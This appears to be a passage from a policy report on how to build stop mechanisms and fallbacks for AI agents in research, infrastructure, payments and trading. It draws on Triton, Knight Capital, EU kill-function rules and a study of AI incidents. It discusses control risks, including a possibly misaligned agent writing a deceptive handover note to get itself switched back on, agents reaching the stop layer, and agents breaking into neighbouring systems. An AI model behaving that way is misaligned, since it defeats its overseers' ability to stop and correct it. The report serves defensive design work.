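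Such a layer can block a payment, but it has no information about why the agent was making it. One solution is to take away the agent's access first and then have it write a handover note that lists its unfinished changes and what it intended to do next. A person or a separate program checks each item and carries out whatever is needed. If the fault was an error, the note is useful but may contain the same mistake. If the agent may have misaligned aims, its operator should treat the note as possibly deceptive. Conitzer raises a similar concern that an AI might design the work it leaves behind to trick people into switching it back on.

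An operator who suspects misalignment can rely more on records from before the trouble began, if the agent could not alter them.

### The Triton attack

Moving the stop outside the agent protects the stop only if the agent cannot reach it. In 2017, attackers reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East and used malware known as Triton to target the Triconex controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how they moved from the plant's office network to its control network and then to the safety system.

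The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* sets out the charges. Prosecutors allege that a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute and others designed Triton to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. The attackers could then have damaged the plant and injured people nearby. No court has tested these allegations.

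Bugs in the attackers' malware caused several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant automatically entered a safe state. According to the indictment, this happened twice. Investigators looking into the shutdown found the malware.

The controllers' fail-safe design protected the plant on both occasions, because a fault in the safety layer shut it down. But the controllers detected the fault only because the attackers had made an error. Better malware might have left the plant running without protection, and its operators would have taken more risks than they realised. A stopping layer for an AI agent needs the same fail-safe response. It also needs regular tests in which someone triggers a real stop, because a compromised layer may still report that it is working.

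Whether or not they exploited a defect in the controllers, the attackers could reach the safety system through a route from the office network. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by the security company Dragos, found that the malware exploited no inherent vulnerability in the manufacturer's products. The FBI later described a vulnerability that the manufacturer had fixed in a new version in June 2018.

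The FBI's advice is mostly about removing such routes. It recommends an isolated network for the safety system, one-way links for any data that must leave it, and locked cabinets for the controllers. A physical key determines whether anyone can reprogram a controller, and operators should see an alarm whenever the key is in the programming position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adds that staff should remove the key and store it securely.

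Most of these measures have counterparts for AI agents, although this comparison is the report's own. The stopping layer can run on separate machines, with credentials the agent never handles. It can receive the agent's logs through a one-way link, and changing its rules can require two people and trigger an alert. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure, so a laboratory cannot assume that its agents will stay out of neighbouring systems.

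Because the layer is isolated from the agent, it has to judge the agent's behaviour from limited information, so some of its stops will be unnecessary. The petrochemical plant could tolerate two unplanned shutdowns. A service that cannot tolerate them needs a fallback that is also beyond the agent's reach.

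## Research, infrastructure and economic work compared

How well a service tolerates an unnecessary stop depends on the agent's job. The three sorting questions are whether a safe state exists, whether the working parts can reach it, and how long it lasts. The answers can differ even between jobs that sound alike. For example, paying suppliers and approving card purchases are both payments work, but a supplier can usually wait a few days and a shopper at a till can't.

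The table applies the questions to eleven roles. The classifications are this report's own, and the times are rough estimates that an operator would have to replace with measurements.

| Role | Tolerable outage time | What a stop leaves behind | Available fallback | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature or coding agent without access to live systems | Days to weeks | Drafts and unfinished code | People, or another model | Fail-safe |
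| Manager of a training run | Hours, if the run pauses too | A run that continues unsupervised, unless something pauses it | A script that saves the model and pauses the run | Fail-safe, with a wind-down |
| Laboratory agent growing living cells | Minutes during some steps, a day or two between them | Cells in a harmful liquid, or short of nutrients | A technician, or a simple program | Fail-operational during those steps, otherwise fail-safe |
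| Monitor of other agents | Seconds, if the agents keep acting | Unchecked actions | A second monitor, or a block on the agents | Set by the most demanding agent it guards |
| Adviser to grid or plant operators | Hours to days, if the operators can work unaided | Half-followed advice | The operators and their usual tools | Fail-safe |
| Direct controller of pumps or a process | Seconds to hours | Equipment at its last setting | A conventional controller | Fail-operational function; the agent may be fail-passive |
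| Repairer of cloud services | Minutes during a fault, otherwise hours | Servers out of use, half-finished repairs | Engineers on call | Fail-passive |
| Payer of suppliers | Days, until bills fall due | Payments with unknown outcomes | Finance staff | Fail-safe, with a wind-down |
| Approver of card purchases | Seconds | Refused purchases | Approval limits set in advance | Fail-operational |
| Customer service agent, ordinary questions | Hours | Unanswered questions, promises already made | Staff | Fail-safe |
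| Trader | None for managing positions in a fast market | Open orders and positions | Traders with separate access | Fail-safe for sending orders, fail-operational for managing positions |

### Research

Most research work has a safe state that is easy to reach. If an agent stops partway through a literature review, its notes stay where they are, and a coding agent's unfinished changes usually sit in a separate copy of the code until someone returns to them. A safe state is harder to reach if the coding agent also releases its code to customers, because stopping may leave an update half installed.

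A long stop can seriously delay research without being dangerous. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research agents were doing 3.1 days of work for each day worked by a person, or about 76 per cent of the total. If all the agents stopped, people would have to continue with about a quarter of the usual working time. The figure measures time rather than results, so research might slow by more or less than that. Most of the harm would be to the company's schedule, but a delay in fixing a flaw in a model that customers already use would leave them exposed for longer.

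An agent that manages a training run needs more care, because stopping the agent does not stop the run. Suppose the run uses 10,000 processors at $2 an hour each and saves a copy of the model every 30 minutes. A sudden halt to the run loses an average of 15 minutes of training, worth $5,000. Leaving the processors idle for a 60-hour weekend afterward costs another $1.2 million. Having an engineer on call would save the company far more money than copying the model more often.

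Letting the training run continue without the agent that manages it avoids idle time, but nobody would notice if the model started learning to cheat at its tasks. A short script can make the agent fail-safe by saving a copy of the model and pausing the run whenever the agent stops reporting. The company can calculate the cost of the idle time beforehand.

With living material, whether an agent can safely stop can change within minutes. Suppose an agent directs a robot that grows human cells. To move cells out of a crowded dish, the robot adds trypsin, an enzyme that loosens them, and about five minutes later adds a liquid that stops the enzyme. If the agent halts before the liquid is added, the enzyme starts to damage the cells. Once the cells are in fresh dishes in an incubator, they can do without the agent for a day or two, until they need new nutrients. Frozen cells can last for years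 if someone keeps the freezer cold, but freezing them properly takes hours.

The agent therefore has to be fail-operational for about five minutes at a time. A simple program could finish the enzyme step, or the laboratory could allow that step only when a technician is nearby. An experiment on live animals is harder to leave unattended because the animals need food and water every day.

A monitor that checks other agents' actions is the most demanding research role in the table. If it watches 500 agents that each act every five seconds, a ten-minute outage lets through 60,000 unchecked actions. The operator can make the monitor fail-safe by blocking every agent's actions until it returns, but then each failure stops all 500 agents. Stopping them is acceptable if they are all reading papers. If one of them is halfway through the enzyme step, either the monitor needs a backup or that agent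 needs a fallback that can finish the step without the monitor.

### Infrastructure

In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of Genie, a generative AI tool that reads and analyses reports of equipment outages for engineers. At that stage Genie had no authority to switch anything on or off. If it stops working, the engineers can go back to reading the reports themselves. An advisory tool like this is therefore fail-safe as long as the operator keeps enough people who can do the work.

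An agent that controls equipment directly has much more authority. For example, the reinforcement-learning system at ENEOS Materials directly controls part of a chemical plant. When a controller like this stops, the equipment may stay at its last setting.

For example, an agent might run the pumps that fill a town's water tower. The tower can hold 2,000 cubic metres and contains 1,500 when the agent stops, and the town uses 250 an hour. If the pumps are off, the tower is empty in six hours. If they are on and deliver 400 cubic metres an hour, it overflows in a little over three, so neither setting is a safe state. But a float switch that turns the pumps on when the level is low and off when it is high can keep the town supplied, though the electricity bill will be higher than with an agent that pumps when power is cheap. The water supply has to be fail-operational, but the agent only has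 to hand over to the switch without disturbing the supply.

The available time is much shorter on an electricity grid, where generation must match demand from second to second. Conventional governors at power stations adjust the stations' output automatically. If an agent replaced them, no person could take over quickly enough when it failed.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, introduced in 2025, repairs cloud services. Its owner can require it to propose each repair and wait for a person's approval, or let it carry out repairs itself. If the agent stops when it needs approval for repairs, someone already knows about the fault, but if it stops while working on its own, the engineer on call may have to work out what it was doing.

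Suppose such an agent is updating 20 servers, four at a time, and stops with four of them out of use. The other 16 can handle the load at night. But when the service is running at 85 per cent of its full capacity, it needs 17 servers, so it slows down or starts to fail. The agent should therefore make such changes when the service is quiet, or take fewer servers out at once.

Amazon's cloud business had a related failure in October 2025, although the cause was conventional automation, not an AI agent. Two copies of a program that maintained internet addresses interfered with each other and left a major database service in one region without an address. The program could not repair the record, so engineers corrected it by hand. The database service was unavailable for nearly three hours, and some services that depended on it took most of the day to recover. Amazon then switched the program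 off worldwide until it could fix the fault. Amazon could operate without the program for a time, but stopping it would not have restored the service unless the address was also corrected.

### Payments and customer service

An agent that pays suppliers can stop for days, provided someone resolves any payments whose outcomes are unknown. An agent that approves card purchases has to decide while the customer waits. Card networks can already approve purchases within limits set by the bank when the bank's system does not respond. This fallback is a degraded mode, since the simple limits will let through some fraud and refuse some honest customers.

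Stopping a customer service agent does not cancel the promises it has made. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to compensate him. If an agent has given the same wrong answer to 500 people, its operator still has to find them and decide what to honour after stopping it.

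Most customer questions can wait a few hours, but the same service line may also receive urgent calls. A gas company's agent, for example, might handle both billing questions and leak reports. The company can either give the whole line a fallback that starts immediately or send leak reports straight to people. The second option is much cheaper and lets the company stop the agent whenever it has doubts.

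### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a fault in automated trading software cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated, and Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

The software was a router called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

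Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. When the new orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders to the market regardless of how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to some 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

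Knight could have caught the fault before the market opened at 9.30 a.m. From about 8.01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them in time.

Senior staff then saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit had no effect because Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The monitoring tool did not display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had built automatic shutdowns, but only for some of one trading group's strategies.

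The company had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. Technical staff looked for the cause while the router continued to trade. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made things worse because incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Disconnecting the router would have been better. It would have delayed some customers' orders, but staff could have done it without understanding the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

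The stop would still have left Knight with positions to manage. When the orders finally ended, it held a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks (shares it owned) and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others (shares it had sold and would have to buy back). The two sides largely offset each other if the whole market rose or fell, but not if individual stocks moved differently. Someone therefore had to manage the positions until Knight closed them, just as a reactor still needs cooling after its chain reaction stops.

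Stopping sooner would have left much smaller positions to manage. At a steady rate, the positions would have grown by about $150 million a minute, so stopping after five minutes would have left about $740 million instead of $6.65 billion. The actual growth was probably uneven because of the failed repair.

Knight's trades also affected other investors, some of whom got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some better. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

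The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the agency's first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. It also found that Knight had responded too narrowly to earlier incidents. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly kept using test data on the Monday after a weekend disaster recovery test, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that fault but did not consider whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. The incident also shows that a fallback drill can cause a failure if staff do not return the system to normal afterwards.

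### The European kill function

EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have the kind of emergency control that Knight lacked. The detailed requirements under MiFID II, the EU's main directive on financial markets, are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, known as RTS 6. Article 12 requires "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders at any trading venue.

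ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, explains that the firm must be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset, with one decision. The firm does not need a single physical button to do this. The guidance also suggests gradual procedures, to limit the risk that a mass withdrawal disturbs the market.

An unexecuted order is an offer that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose an algorithm offers to buy 10,000 shares at £20 each, and sellers have accepted the offer for 6,000 of them when the firm uses the kill function. The function cancels the order for the other 4,000. The firm still owns the 6,000 shares, which cost £120,000, and it loses £6,000 if their price falls by 5 per cent. Perez gives a similar example in which an AI agent sells an investor's whole portfolio, and stopping the agent cannot undo the completed trades.

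Cancelling orders would not have been enough at Knight, because the router would have sent new ones. Another article of RTS 6 addresses this by requiring an automatic control that disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff re-enables it. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second on average, so a limit of 10,000 would have stopped it in about seven seconds.

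Article 14 requires the firm to have alternative arrangements for managing its outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. The firm must review and test these arrangements every year. The regulation does not specify who should take over the positions or how quickly, so two firms could comply with very different fallbacks.

Trading venues must also have a kill function. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires it for three situations: when a member asks because it is technically unable to delete its own orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, and after a suspension by the market operator or a regulator. This helps if an agent is suspect, because the agent cannot disable the venue's kill function by interfering with the firm's own systems.

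The EU's definition of algorithmic trading is broad enough to include many AI agents that trade for investment firms. Trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, which would include its price or timing, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). It still counts as algorithmic when people intervene in the process, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. A firm therefore probably could not avoid the rules by having a trader approve each order that an agent had priced. Both sources describe a briefing that ESMA (2026) published in February, which also touches on the growing use of AI in trading.

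### What was missing in 1,400 incidents

Knight could have disconnected its router but had no procedure for doing so. Perez studied what is missing when nobody stops a harmful AI system across many incidents, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules and used two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to classify the rest.

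Both models read the same summary and news reports for each incident and answered three questions:

1. Was the AI system central to the harm?
2. What, if anything, stopped it?
3. Could something have stopped it, and if the means were absent, was the missing element technology or legal authority?

The first question removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. Where the models' answers differed, Perez applied rules he had set in advance or decided the case himself.

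The finding that nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of these incidents depends on a strict definition of stopping, which excludes withdrawing a system after the harm is complete. In 2016, for instance, a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. Under Perez's rules, the incident counts as having no stop, although the mall took its robots out of service within days.

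An automatic cut-off inside the system was responsible for only 32 of the 241 incidents with a stop. Government agencies, courts, infrastructure providers and companies withdrawing their own products were responsible for the rest. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, which was quick for such a decision but would be far too slow for a trading system.

In the 632 incidents where a stop was possible but the means were absent, the missing means depended on the type of harm and the type of system.

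| Incidents | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Agentic systems, any harm | 5 | 30 | 14% |

COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, is an example of missing authority. American courts kept using its scores for years after critics had documented inaccuracy and racial bias, and no institution had the task of suspending it. A 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry is an example of missing technology. The car had brakes, but it could not recognise that it should stop because its cameras did not distinguish the white lorry from a bright sky.

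The result for agentic systems has little bearing on the roles in the first table. Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agentic, and only six of the 30 cases of missing technology are software agents. The others are 15 vehicles, eight robots and one other system. Agentic systems were stopped at a rate of 32 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for systems that assist a person's decision and 18 per cent for the rest. Perez cannot tell whether the higher rate reflects greater caution or greater danger.

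Using language models to classify the incidents adds further uncertainty. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents and on whether a stop was feasible in 60 per cent. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because "no stop" is by far the most common answer. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second. Perez checked 24 answers on which the models agreed and found that they could agree on a wrong answer, although he had deliberately chosen harder cases.

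The finding that authority was usually missing depends heavily on the rule that classifies deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. By this report's calculation, if all 249 counted as missing technology instead, the share of cases missing authority would fall from 80 to about 41 per cent. Perez tests a smaller change, which lowers the share to 68 per cent.

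The database also contains few successful stops, because an agent that someone halts before it does harm seldom makes the news. The 80 per cent figure therefore describes reported harms and does not measure how often a prepared stop fails.

### One model in two roles

If the class belongs to the role rather than the agent, stopping the same model should have different consequences in different roles. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 allows a rough test, because Perez describes them as the same model with different safeguards. A programmer who had used Fable 5 to tidy old code could wait or use another model. A security team that had used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in a hospital's network might have left patients' records exposed for longer. The model and the cause of the stop were the same, so any difference in harm came mainly from the work. Some users of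 Mythos 5 regained access first, which may have been partly because they needed it more, but they were also fewer and easier to vet.

In the reverse test, the role stays the same and the agent changes. If an ambulance service replaces its dispatching agent with one that fails a tenth as often, it will need its fallback a tenth as often, but callers will still need ambulances when the new agent fails, so the role remains fail-operational.

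The agent still affects how its operator can meet the requirement, for example whether it can help with its own wind-down. Its role may also change as people come to depend on it, so an operator who classified the role a year ago may need to reclassify it.

Using one model in several roles can also make it harder to stop in roles where stopping would otherwise be easy. Suppose a bank uses the same model to write code and approve card purchases, through a single account with the developer. If the bank could stop the coding agent separately, the costs might be the same as in the earlier example, £500 for an unnecessary stop and £100,000 for a fault, and stopping would be justified once the probability of a fault exceeded about 0.5 per cent. But if the bank can stop it only by suspending the whole account, card approvals stop too, an unnecessary stop costs £50,000, and the threshold rises to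 about 33 per cent.

Separate credentials for each role would avoid this. RTS 6 similarly requires trading firms to be able to identify which algorithm is responsible for each order, so that they can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the others in place.
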